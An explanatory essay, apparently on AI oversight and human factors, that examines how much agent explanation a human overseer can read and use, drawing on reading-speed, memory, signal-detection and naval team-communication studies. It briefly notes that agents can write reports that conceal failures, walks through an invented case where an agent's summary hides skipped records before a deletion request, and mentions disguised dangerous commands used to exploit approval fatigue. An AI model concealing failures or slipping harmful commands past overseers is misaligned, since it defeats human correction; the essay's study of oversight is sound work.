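# How much explanation a human overseer of AI can use before oversight gets worse

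## What an overseer does with an explanation, and where the limits lie

Human oversight of AI means making people responsible for noticing and correcting what an AI system does wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that supply AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) tell their customers to review the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means checking the system's behaviour against a standard, and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to halting the whole process.

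Much of what an overseer knows about a long piece of AI work comes from explanation, meaning anything the system, or a tool describing it, reports about what the system did, will do, or why. Explanation helps overseers find errors, but reading it takes time and attention they also need for checking. Past some amount, more explanation could lead them to catch fewer errors. Where that point lies depends on what overseers do with the explanations they get.

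Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to move five years of billing records into a new database. After three hours, the agent stops and asks for permission to delete the old database. It provides a 400-word summary and a 60,000-word log containing every command, its output and the agent's running notes. The engineer has half an hour to review them. According to the summary, the move succeeded and a backup exists. But a line deep in the log shows that the import skipped 212 records because of a date format. Another line, thousands of words later, shows that the backup is a copy of the new database, so the skipped records exist only in the old database.

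To answer the request well, the overseer has to read the explanation, keep it in mind, compare it with what she expected, check the doubtful parts, and decide. Each of these steps has a different limit.

### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and provides the best general figure for reading speed. Adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. At the average rate, the engineer would need a little over four hours to read the log, longer than the agent took to do the work. In her half hour she could read about 7,100 words, or 12% of the log.

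An overseer who reads faster may understand less. The reading researcher Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute and tested what people had understood. The share understood fell as the speed rose, and the amount understood per minute peaked at around 300. Other researchers have disputed the exact peak, particularly for listening, but if there is one, an overseer who reads faster than that takes in less per minute as well as less per page. Carver also proposed that people have five reading "gears", from memorising at 138 words a minute to scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate gears beyond the difference between reading and scanning, and scanning only helps someone who already knows which word to look for.

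Some old reading tests come closer to the overseer's job, because students had to spot a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. On easy text they read about 309 words a minute. On two tests with college-level text, Brysbaert reports rates of 212 and 154. Those two tests also lasted longer, but that probably doesn't explain the slower rates, since students who did the easy version for half an hour still averaged 317. Finding errors in difficult text seems to be slow. These tests used ordinary prose, and commands, file paths and error messages may well take longer to check.

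A much-quoted estimate appears to set a lower ceiling. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The 10-bit figure is open to dispute. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, who writes for a company that makes such interfaces, agrees that there is a bottleneck but puts it at less than 50 bits per second.

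Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter. At 238 words a minute and six characters a word, counting the space, a person reads about 24 characters a second, or roughly 24 bits. That rate is above Zheng and Meister's figure and below Angle's. This rough estimate gives no reason to revise reading speeds downwards, but it suggests that no better display will let a person absorb a log as fast as a computer writes one.

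We also shouldn't use the rate of 10 bits per second to calculate how much explanation an overseer can use. The engineer's answer, approve or reject, carries at most one bit, but she might rightly spend twenty minutes on it. Bits also measure only what the reader couldn't have predicted. A page of results that she fully expected contains very little information in this sense, yet she still has to read it to find out that the results are what she expected.

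### Holding, comparing, checking and deciding

Even if the engineer reads the right lines, she still has to put them together. In a 2001 review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded that people can hold about four chunks in mind at once when they cannot rehearse or regroup them. A chunk is whatever a person already knows as a single unit, so an expert can fit more into each one. In the billing case, the engineer can see the danger only by combining four facts, which are the skipped records, the source of the backup, the target of the deletion and the lack of any other copy. Each is harmless alone, and they are scattered across a document the length of a short novel. She also has other things to keep track of. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list the agent's plan, goals, current state and earlier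 actions among the things an overseer must follow, and argue that current interfaces do not support that load. Written notes help, but they also take time.

Comparison requires a prior expectation. The engineer will notice a wrong total if she knows roughly how many records the old database holds, but otherwise any total will look plausible. The order of reading also matters. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before making their own, and the engineer read "the move succeeded" first. Mitchell and colleagues also note that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, which works only as long as their mental model of the agent is accurate.

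Checking means looking at evidence other than the agent's own account, for example by counting the rows in both databases. Rereading the summary isn't a check, because agents can produce reports that conceal failures. The limit on checking is mostly time, and reading uses up the same time. An overseer who has T minutes, reads W words at r words a minute, and needs c minutes per check can make (T − W/r) / c checks, rounded down. If a check takes five minutes, reading only the 400-word summary leaves time for five checks, reading 2,000 words leaves time for four, and reading 5,000 leaves time for one.

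This doesn't mean she should read only the summary. Reading the extra 1,600 words leaves time for one fewer check, but it might show her which of the remaining four to do first. Reading the next 3,000 words takes the time of three more checks, so they would have to be very informative to be worth reading.

The overseer then decides whether to act. Gaube and colleagues stress that she must both understand that action is necessary and have the control to take it. An engineer who can only click "approve" or lose three hours of work has little real control. People who approve one prompt after another also become less willing to check and stop looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Researchers have tested this weakness with disguised dangerous commands.

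### Explanation available, read and used

Discussions of transparency often fail to distinguish between how much explanation is available, how much the overseer reads, and how much would change her decision. These amounts can differ by orders of magnitude. In the billing case, 60,400 words are available, and the overseer might read the summary plus 2,000 words of the log. She may never reach the two lines that would change her decision.

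How much explanation is available, how much overseers read, and how much changes their decisions need different measurements. Available words are easy to count. Measuring how much overseers read takes eye-tracking or records of scrolling and timing, and scrolling records probably overstate it, since people don't always read a page they have open. To learn whether a passage changes decisions, an experimenter has to show it to some overseers, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups approve. A passage can also make decisions worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

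Explanation bandwidth is the amount of explanation per hour that an overseer can read, understand and use in decisions. A supplier that doubles the length of its logs provides more explanation but may not increase bandwidth, and may reduce it if the important lines become harder to find. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly treats oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas conventional computing organised it around commands.

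An explanation can be useful even if no one reads it right away. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone stops a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A log too long to read in half an hour may be what those developers need, but it doesn't help the engineer with a request on her screen.

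### Measuring whether oversight has got worse

The central measure of whether oversight has degraded is the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the overseer stops. Its complement is overreliance, which means accepting an output when it is wrong. An overseer who rejects everything would score perfectly on both, so researchers also need the decision time and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs that the overseer rejects.

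Many organisations will find it easier to track how often the overseer agrees with the AI system. The invented counts below show how badly this measure can mislead. An overseer reviews 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, first with short explanations and then with long, persuasive ones.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs stopped (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
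| Good outputs rejected (of 80) | 12 | 4 |
| Good outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | 74% | 88% |
| **Correct decisions overall** | 82% | 84% |
| **Catch rate** | 70% | 40% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 15% | 5% |

Agreement rises by 14 points. The share of correct decisions also rises slightly, because good outputs outnumber bad ones four to one and the overseer now approves more of the good ones. But the number of errors she misses doubles. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm rises from 72 units to 124.

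Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can be applied to the same numbers to explain why the catch rate fell. It separately measures how well a person can tell good from bad and how readily they say "bad". The measure of ability is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ falls only slightly, from about 1.56 to 1.39, so most of the drop in the catch rate comes from the overseer becoming readier to accept. An overseer who has become too trusting may need a different remedy from one who can no longer follow the material.

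An organisation can compute agreement and decision time from its own records, but it can compute a catch rate only if someone knows which outputs were wrong. Experimenters usually plant errors for this reason. Decision time is hard to interpret, because a faster approval could mean that the explanation was clearer or that the person has stopped reading.

Workload, the demand that a task puts on a person's time and attention, often serves as an early warning. The most common questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also pick which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload, and these choices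 are used to weight the average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the weighting. Because people give their ratings after the task, the index measures how the work felt but can't show when a person became overloaded.

The other common measure is the share of time an overseer spends busy, which is easier to collect continuously. People tend to underestimate how steeply waiting times rise with it. Suppose requests reach one overseer at random and take 10 minutes each on average, with some taking much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, a request waits 10 minutes on average when she is busy half the time, 40 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, and 90 minutes when she is busy 90% of the time. She therefore has a backlog long before she runs out of spare time, which gives her good reason to skim.

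### Why the limit presses harder in 2026

Human reading speed and working memory are not improving, while the amount of work an agent can finish between two reports is growing quickly. The standard measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5, which it added to its chart in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to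 measure.

The horizon measures task difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an overseer might receive 16 hours' worth of skilled human work within one working day. If the explanation for a one-hour task takes ten minutes to read, and explanations grow in proportion to the work, the explanation for a 16-hour task takes two hours and forty minutes to read.

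The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

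A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

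These are reasons to be cautious about forecasts of automation, but if anything they make the problem of oversight worse. Even on METR's own tasks, a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. If agents do less well on messy real work, more of the work an overseer reviews will be wrong.

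## What communication costs a team

Communication overhead is the time and attention a team spends exchanging information instead of doing the task. Jean MacMillan, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty set out the idea in "Communication overhead: the hidden cost of team cognition", a chapter in a book edited by Salas and Fiore (2004). According to Butchibabu's (2016) summary, exchanging information can use up time and mental resources, and more communication can overload people.

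When one member of a six-person team speaks for a minute on a channel that everyone hears, all six lose a minute of work, so the message takes six person-minutes. Anyone who was halfway through something else also has to find their place again. The message is still worth sending if it saves more time than it takes, for example by stopping two people from doing the same job, so a team can communicate too little as well as too much.

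### Counting channels

A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible two-way channels, because each person can pair with n−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Six people have 15 channels and twelve have 66. In a blog post about workplace chat, *Communication is a sign of dysfunction*, Cipriani (2023) argues that communication overhead also approaches n², and that this is why big teams fail to deliver.

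The formula overstates the load in a hierarchy. An overseer and her ten agents form a group of eleven with 55 possible channels, but she is on only ten of them. The other 45 connect agents to each other and add nothing to her load unless she has to check what passed along them. Her load grows in proportion to the number of agents, not its square.

The formula also leaves out how much people send. If each of ten agents sends four messages an hour, and each message takes a minute to read, the overseer spends 40 minutes of every hour reading. Halving the number of messages each agent sends would save her as much reading time as halving the number of agents, but it wouldn't change the number of channels.

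### Dividing the work so that people talk less

If communication takes a lot of time and effort, an organisation can try to divide its work so that people need to communicate less. The US Office of Naval Research funded a long series of experiments on this approach, called Adaptive Architectures for Command and Control. Earlier naval training studies had found that successful teams lowered their overhead by changing how they coordinated. Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple explain in *Analysis of Team Communications* that the new programme tried to lower overhead by changing who controlled what.

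*When Do Organizations Need to Change (Part I)?* (Diedrich, Entin and colleagues, 2003) compared two ways of dividing a simulated military mission among officers. In functional teams, each officer handled one or two kinds of work, such as air warfare, across the whole map. In divisional teams, each officer covered one area with a ship that could do a bit of everything. A task that needed one asset from each of three specialties would take three people in a functional team, but perhaps only one in a divisional team. A task that needed several assets of the same kind suited the functional team better.

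The researchers wrote two missions, one to suit each structure. Eight teams of six officers, four teams per structure, then played both missions while observers recorded who spoke to whom and about what. Neither structure was better overall. Both kinds of team talked more and completed a smaller share of their tasks when the mission didn't suit them. The volume of communication almost doubled in the functional teams but rose much less in the divisional teams.

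Teams did the tasks they got to about as quickly and accurately as before, so the main harm was that they left more tasks undone. An overseer could similarly check some outputs carefully and never reach the rest. Her catch rate would look fine if her employer calculated it only from the outputs she reviewed.

Evidence that the officers felt busier is weaker. Diedrich and colleagues report a p-value just under 0.08 for the rise in workload, which is consistent with a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.16. When asked how they could tell that performance was slipping, officers gave 70 answers, 16 of which concerned communication and coordination, including "too much chatter". But people who get too many messages may still want more of the useful ones, since nearly a quarter of the suggestions for improvement were for decision aids, such as automatic alerts that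 tasks were waiting or that a unit had run out of ammunition.

The experiment doesn't show that talking made the teams perform worse. The unsuitable missions forced officers to combine their assets, which takes time even when people say little, and talking more may have been the best response.

An earlier experiment suggests that teams can handle some extra work. Entin, Diedrich and colleagues (2002), in *Awareness and C2 Organizational Structure*, had seven teams work in both structures. Average workload was 11.6 on a 21-point scale in the functional structure and 10.8 in the divisional one, but the teams attacked about the same share of targets in each. The researchers suggest that officers in the functional structure were more aware of how busy their colleagues were, and that this made up for the extra work. Their data only partly support this, since awareness differed in the first trial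 but not overall. A simpler explanation is that the workload was moderate and the difference small.

### What teams lose when they coordinate less

*Assessments of Simulated Performance of Alternative Architectures for Command and Control* (Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues, 1999) compared a traditional six-officer structure with two structures, one of six officers and one of four, that computer models had optimised to need less coordination. The teams had to carry out seven planned tasks, such as taking an airport, and deal with threats that appeared without warning.

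| | Traditional, six officers | Low-coordination, six officers | Low-coordination, four officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on planned tasks | 84.0% | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Score against surprise Silkworm missile sites | 289 | 219 | 188 |
| Enemy attacks that got through | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.3 |

The low-coordination structure with six officers did best on the planned tasks, while the traditional structure did best against the surprise missile sites. The second result could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and the evidence for the first is only slightly stronger (p = 0.08). The figures also combine each team's last practice run with its real one, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

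Still, the pattern matches what officers had predicted. In the previous experiment, all nine teams chose the traditional structure over the optimised ones, partly because they thought that having to coordinate would help them respond to unexpected events and keep track of the whole mission. This matters for oversight because many of the errors an overseer needs to catch are unexpected. Messages that seem unnecessary during routine work might help her recognise when something unusual is happening.

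Having fewer communication channels doesn't always make a team perform better. The four-officer structure had six possible channels instead of 15, but nearly twice as many enemy attacks got through, a statistically significant difference. This was probably because four people had to do the work of six, though Hocevar and colleagues couldn't rule out differences in how well the teams coordinated.

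### The amount of communication and its quality

These experiments used small numbers of military teams. *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, covers a much wider range. It found that team performance was significantly more strongly related to the quality of communication than to its frequency. Of the eight common types of communication measure, information elaboration, which roughly means contributing information and working through it together, was the most closely related to performance. Frequency had the weakest relationship, whether team members estimated it or researchers counted it.

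There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Researchers often measure quality by asking team members how clear the information was, and people on a successful team may remember it as clearer than it was. Frequency could also matter despite its weak correlation. If teams do badly when they communicate too little or too much, the two effects partly cancel in a straight-line correlation. There could therefore be a point at which more explanation makes oversight worse, even if such a correlation doesn't show it.

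Communication probably explains only a modest part of how well teams do. Grote (2023) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues of how well teams adapt to change. Adaptive performance had a correlation of 0.22 with communication and 0.30 with coordination. Squaring these correlations shows that communication accounts for about 5% of the variation in adaptive performance between teams, and coordination for about 9%.

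Good teams may cut routine talk but keep reasons and warnings, which would reconcile two findings. Nancy Cooke, who studies how teams think, told the podcast MINDWORKS that people who knew their teammates' roles talked less than poor teams did, and only about the important parts of a situation. But in a 1990 flight-simulator study by Judith Orasanu, which Hutchins and colleagues describe, the captains of better crews stated more plans, explained more and gave more warnings.

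It's less clear how much better communication would help someone who works with an AI agent. *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the meta-analysis, reports that better communication was associated with better performance in face-to-face teams and in teams whose members already knew each other, but not in virtual teams or teams whose members were unfamiliar with each other. An overseer reading text from a newly installed agent has more in common with the latter two.

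A team that communicates enough to coordinate well may do well even if its members feel overloaded. In *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance*, Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues (1998) found that how much management teams communicated, what they communicated about and which technologies they used all predicted both coordination and overload, but only coordination predicted success.

This finding is a reason not to treat a high workload score as proof that oversight has failed, but it doesn't show that overload is harmless for an overseer. Managers may be able to put off less important work or stay late, but an overseer with half an hour to approve or reject an irreversible action can't do either.

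### What happens to talk when a team gets busy

A more recent experiment tested how communication changes when a team has more to do. Forty teams of three university participants fought simulated wildfires in two 12-minute missions, one with more than twice as many fires as the other. In some teams, each person controlled one type of vehicle, so teammates depended heavily on each other. In the others, each person had one vehicle of every type.

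In the busier mission, teams spent more time talking but didn't speak more often. Each utterance lasted longer and people spoke more slowly, although the researchers had expected shorter, faster messages. The researchers considered that fighting the fires might have left less attention for speaking, or that people might have been taking more care to be understood, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

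Communication also became more centralised, but only in teams whose members depended heavily on each other. It centred mostly on the person with the helicopters, which were the best vehicles for finding fires. An overseer of several agents is in a similar position, because only she can answer their requests for approval. Adding agents may therefore overload her even if the average workload across the system is low.

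Teams that spent more of the busy mission talking tended to perform better. This goes against the simple rule that less communication is better, but the participants had few other ways to coordinate because they couldn't see each other and had little experience together. Teams with less centralised communication also tended to do better. These are correlations from an exploratory study that tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests.

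The experiment also suggests that questionnaires miss some of the load. How much people talked wasn't strongly related to how demanding they said the communication was. Questionnaires alone accounted for 23% of the variation in performance during the busy mission, and adding three measures of speech raised this to 49%. After adjustment for the number of measures, the figures were 15% and 39%. An organisation could likewise track the number and length of the messages an overseer receives, as well as asking her how busy she feels.

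### When sending costs almost nothing

The burden of receiving messages carries over fairly directly to AI oversight. Cummings (2004) describes a display for a similarly structured job, in which one controller redirects several missiles in flight while receiving status reports, instructions and queries through a chat box. The controller reads these messages in addition to doing the main task.

Writing takes an AI agent much less time than it takes a person. Suppose a colleague takes ten minutes to write a 400-word report. At the average reading speed, the overseer can read it in less than two minutes, so the writer spends most of the time and has a good reason to leave out anything trivial. An agent can write the same report in seconds, for perhaps a few cents, but the overseer needs just as long to read it. Cipriani makes a similar point about people using chat, where sending a message takes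 almost no effort. Because writing time doesn't limit how much an agent sends, the overseer or the designer of the system has to set a limit.

The remedy from the command experiments is also riskier with AI. Those teams could reduce communication by giving one officer everything needed for a task, because the other officers' messages served mostly to get the task done. An organisation can likewise give an agent all the permissions it needs, so that it never has to stop and ask. In the billing example, that would have saved the engineer half an hour of reading, but it would also have let the agent delete the only copy of the 212 skipped records.

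## How teams coordinate with fewer requests

A team can send fewer messages without giving anyone new powers if its members share information before anyone has to ask for it. If an officer reports that an aircraft is descending as soon as he sees it, his captain doesn't have to interrupt him to ask. Researchers call it implicit coordination when team members anticipate what others need, and explicit coordination when they ask for information or action and answer such requests.

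After six years of experiments, Serfaty and Kleinman (1990) proposed in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination* that teams move from explicit to implicit coordination as their workload rises. When there is little to do, people have time to make and answer requests. When they get busy, they predict what their teammates will need. Under a still heavier load, teams fall back on plans they wrote in advance or, if they have a leader, on the leader's directions.

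This shift would make sense because a request takes more time than an unrequested report. Someone has to notice that she lacks a fact, ask for it and wait, and a colleague has to stop and answer. But unrequested reports waste time if nobody needed them. Suppose an overseer takes m minutes to read a report and q minutes to ask for one, and would have asked for a share p of the reports. Reading them all takes her less time than requesting only the ones she wants if p is greater than m / (m + q). If reading takes one minute and asking takes half a minute, she saves time only if she would have asked for more than two-thirds of the reports.

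That sum leaves out facts the engineer wouldn't have known to ask about. In the billing example, she had no reason to ask whether the import had skipped records with an unusual date format, so one unrequested line about it could justify reading dozens of others. But questions interrupt less when the colleague is an AI agent, because answering them doesn't take another person away from their work.

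### The anticipation ratio

Researchers usually measure implicit coordination with the anticipation ratio, the number of unrequested messages sent to a person divided by the number of requests that person makes. If a coding agent sends its overseer 24 unrequested reports in an hour and she asks it 8 questions, the ratio is 3. Researchers generally take a ratio above 1 to mean that the team is anticipating what the person needs.

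Researchers compute the ratio differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, divides unrequested messages by requests, as above. Others divide all messages by requests. If the agent also sends 8 answers, the hour contains 40 messages, and the second formula gives 40/8, or 5. Because every request is itself a message, this formula never gives a value below 1, and a value above 1 is not evidence of anticipation.

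Neither version of the ratio measures how much the overseer has to read. It is 3 both when an agent sends 6 reports and gets 2 questions and when it sends 240 reports and gets 80. The ratio also rises whenever she asks fewer questions, whether because the agent has told her everything she needs or because she has given up.

### An experiment with naval officers

The best-known test of the hypothesis is an experiment called Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training, or TACT. It was part of a US Navy programme on decisions under stress, which had become a more urgent subject after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The research company Alphatech designed it, and later researchers often cite Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty's 1999 paper on the experiment.

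Fifty-nine military officers and one civilian formed 12 teams of five, half at a naval school in Rhode Island and half at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Each team ran a simulated combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft. Four subordinates identified and tracked these contacts, and a leader, called the tactical action officer, decided what to do about them. Scenarios lasted 25 to 30 minutes and were set in a crowded Arabian Gulf, with airliners, fishing boats, and friendly and hostile forces. The high-stress versions put more contacts on the screen.

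Every team played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario, went through a training stage, and then played another of each. Four control teams learned nothing significant during the training stage. Four other teams learned to recognise signs of stress in each other and adapt how they coordinated, by watching scripted videos of good and bad teamwork and then practising in two extra scenarios.

The last four teams had the same training, but their leaders also had to respond to a prompt every three minutes by giving them a short assessment of the situation. Members learned how to use these briefings, and after each one they needed to pass on only relevant information that differed from it. This is a form of report by exception, in which a subordinate or system reports only what is unexpected.

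Two naval officers at each site rated the teams on scales from 1 to 7. Green, who had taken part in the experiment as a student, analysed the ratings in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994).

| Average rating | Control | Training | Training plus briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before | 3.56 | 3.56 | 4.69 |
| Performance after | 3.58 | 4.28 | 5.52 |
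| Teamwork before | 3.40 | 3.54 | 4.56 |
| Teamwork after | 3.53 | 4.26 | 5.42 |

The control teams hardly changed, while both trained groups improved by more than 0.7 points on each scale. Differences between the three groups were statistically significant for both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). A later meta-analysis of team training also found a small-to-moderate benefit to performance.

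It's much less clear that the briefings helped. The teams that received them were already more than a point ahead before the training stage, and Green never tested them against the teams that had training alone. They improved by only about a tenth of a point more than those teams, though strong teams also had less room to improve. A rough adjustment for their head start, using the figures from Green's main test, puts the benefit of the briefings at about 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The briefings could therefore have been quite useful or have done nothing. The standard error also understates the uncertainty, because it treats each team's two scores as independent.

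The ratings may also be biased. The raters listened to the teams over headphones, so they could hear which leaders gave regular briefings. Different raters worked at the two sites, and those in Rhode Island placed the briefed teams near the top of the scale both before and after training.

The hypothesis suggests that training should help most under stress, but accounts of the experiment differ on whether it did. Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, reports that it did. In Green's figures, teams that received only training improved more in the low-stress scenarios, and stress level had no significant effect on scores. But Green didn't test whether the benefit of training depended on stress, and one pattern fits Serfaty's account. After the training stage, the control teams showed worse teamwork in the high-stress scenario than in the low-stress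 one, while the trained teams did about equally well in both.

### What the best teams did

Serfaty links the teams' improvement to a "dramatic shift" in how they coordinated and communicated, but their higher ratings don't show that they improved by asking for less. The pattern in their messages is more complicated. Two psychologists had recorded each message as a request, an unrequested message or an acknowledgement. Sperry ranked the 12 teams by their performance after the training stage and compared the top four with the bottom three, regardless of which training they had received.

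| Messages per minute | Top four teams | Bottom three teams | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 7.67 | 6.25 | 0.045 |
| Unrequested messages, whole team | 3.63 | 3.06 | 0.042 |
| Unrequested messages from the leader | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.012 |
| Requests from subordinates | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.013 |
| Requests from the leader | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.071 |
| Acknowledgements | 2.10 | 1.28 | 0.013 |

The best teams talked more than the weakest. Their leaders volunteered more information and their subordinates asked for less, which fits the theory. But their leaders also asked more questions, so the best and weakest teams made almost the same number of requests overall. The anticipation ratio was 1.97 in the best teams and 1.65 in the weakest, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.099). More than half of the extra talk in the best teams consisted of acknowledgements such as "roger", from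 which the sender knows not to repeat the message.

For information going to the leader, the anticipation ratio was higher in the weakest teams (3.42) than in the best (1.69, p = 0.027). Sperry's explanation is that subordinates in both groups volunteered about as much information, but the better leaders probably knew what else to ask. Once they had a contact's bearing and range, they might go on to ask about its altitude and earlier movements. This explanation is better than the usual interpretation of the ratio, which would mean that the weakest teams anticipated their leaders' needs twice as well. An overseer who understands an agent's work may likewise ask it more questions, and a company that used the anticipation ratio as a target would rate her lower for doing so.

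In some cases the best teams seem to have needed no message at all. Subordinates in the weakest teams asked each other to do things 0.45 times a minute, compared with 0.17 in the best teams (p = 0.001). Sperry suggests that subordinates in the weakest teams were repeating orders the leader had given at the start, such as to warn any contact that came within 25 miles of the ship, and again at 15 and 10 miles. Subordinates don't need to make these requests if everyone follows the leader's original orders.

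The messages don't support the claim that teams shift towards implicit coordination as they get busier. In the high-stress scenarios, teams sent 30% more unrequested messages per minute than in the low-stress ones, but they made 48% more requests. The anticipation ratio rose from 1.67 to 2.29 over the course of a low-stress scenario but fell from 2.09 to 1.45 over a high-stress one. This could fit Serfaty and Kleinman's hypothesis, since they also expected teams to turn to plans and leaders under the heaviest load. But unless researchers specify in advance how heavy that load is, almost any result could fit the hypothesis.

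Sperry's comparison covers seven teams and more than 56 measures of communication, so about three measures would differ significantly between the groups by chance alone. It also mixes teams with different training. If the top four were mostly the teams with briefings, their leaders volunteered more partly because they were prompted to. One briefing every three minutes adds at least 0.33 messages a minute, most of the 0.46 gap between the two groups' leaders.

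### When the team hears what the leader thinks

An earlier experiment gives a reason to worry about regular briefings. In the Situation Assessment in Naval Teams (SAINT) experiment of December 1991, air-defence teams judged whether contacts were hostile, and the researchers varied whether members received their leader's current assessment. Gough (1992), in *The Effects of Team Leader Feedback on Situation Assessment*, found that this feedback reduced explicit coordination and raised error rates, but didn't change how heavy the workload felt.

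Someone who looked only at communication and workload would have thought the feedback helped. A company that changes how its agents report could make the same mistake if overseers ask fewer questions and feel no busier, because it usually can't see its catch rate. A related experiment called CHIPS, which Sperry summarises, had a similar result to SAINT. Teams performed worse when subordinates received more feedback, and also when stress or risk was greater.

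Gough found some evidence that the feedback caused confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, but recommended more research. If so, this is a serious problem for report by exception, which relies on members to compare what they see with the leader's assessment and speak up when the two differ. Hearing the assessment may make them less likely to notice a difference, or to think it worth mentioning. Suppose the leader has said that an aircraft is hostile and a subordinate picks up a signal typical of an airliner. The subordinate may put it down to faulty equipment and keep quiet, and the leader may take the silence as agreement.

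TACT and SAINT don't necessarily contradict each other. The briefed teams in TACT had also learned about teamwork and how to use the briefings, and the ratings don't show how many more errors they would have caught without the briefings. Green was worried enough by Gough's finding to recommend training subordinates to speak out when they disagree with the leader, since they may know a critical fact that the leader doesn't.

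An overseer could create the same problem when she writes instructions for an agent. Suppose the engineer tells her agent that the backup is complete and asks to hear only about problems. The agent may then assume the backup needs no checking and never mention that it is a copy of the new database. She could instead ask the agent what it found out about the backup before telling it what she believes. She would have one more report to read, but it wouldn't depend on her assumption.

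### Goal information and status updates

The anticipation ratio counts all unrequested messages equally, whether or not they are useful. A later experiment, with participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Boston area, examined the content of such messages more closely. Thirteen teams of four collected coloured blocks from nine rooms in a computer simulation and delivered them as quickly as they could. Participants had to stay silent and could see only the blocks in their current room, so they relied on messages picked from a menu.

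| Task | What the team had to deliver | Seconds per block | Messages per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Six blue blocks | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium complexity | 16 blocks in two alternating sequences, with one colour assigned to each person | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| High complexity | Six blocks of five colours in a fixed order, with no assigned colours | 26.3 | 3.4 |

Teams sent more than twice as many messages per block in the most complex task as in the simplest. But each block also took longer, so messages per minute rose by only about 40%, from roughly 5.5 to 7.8. The most complex task had far fewer blocks than the medium one, which suggests that delivering blocks in a particular order required more communication than delivering many of them.

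The researchers then compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest. In the medium and high-complexity tasks, the fastest teams sent unrequested messages at a higher rate and had higher anticipation ratios. The researchers classed unrequested messages about the blocks the team still needed, such as which room contained the next colour, as goal information. They classed all others, such as which room a person was in, as status updates. The fastest teams sent goal information at a higher rate in the most complex task (p = 0.039), while the slowest teams sent more status updates in the simplest one (p < 0.01).

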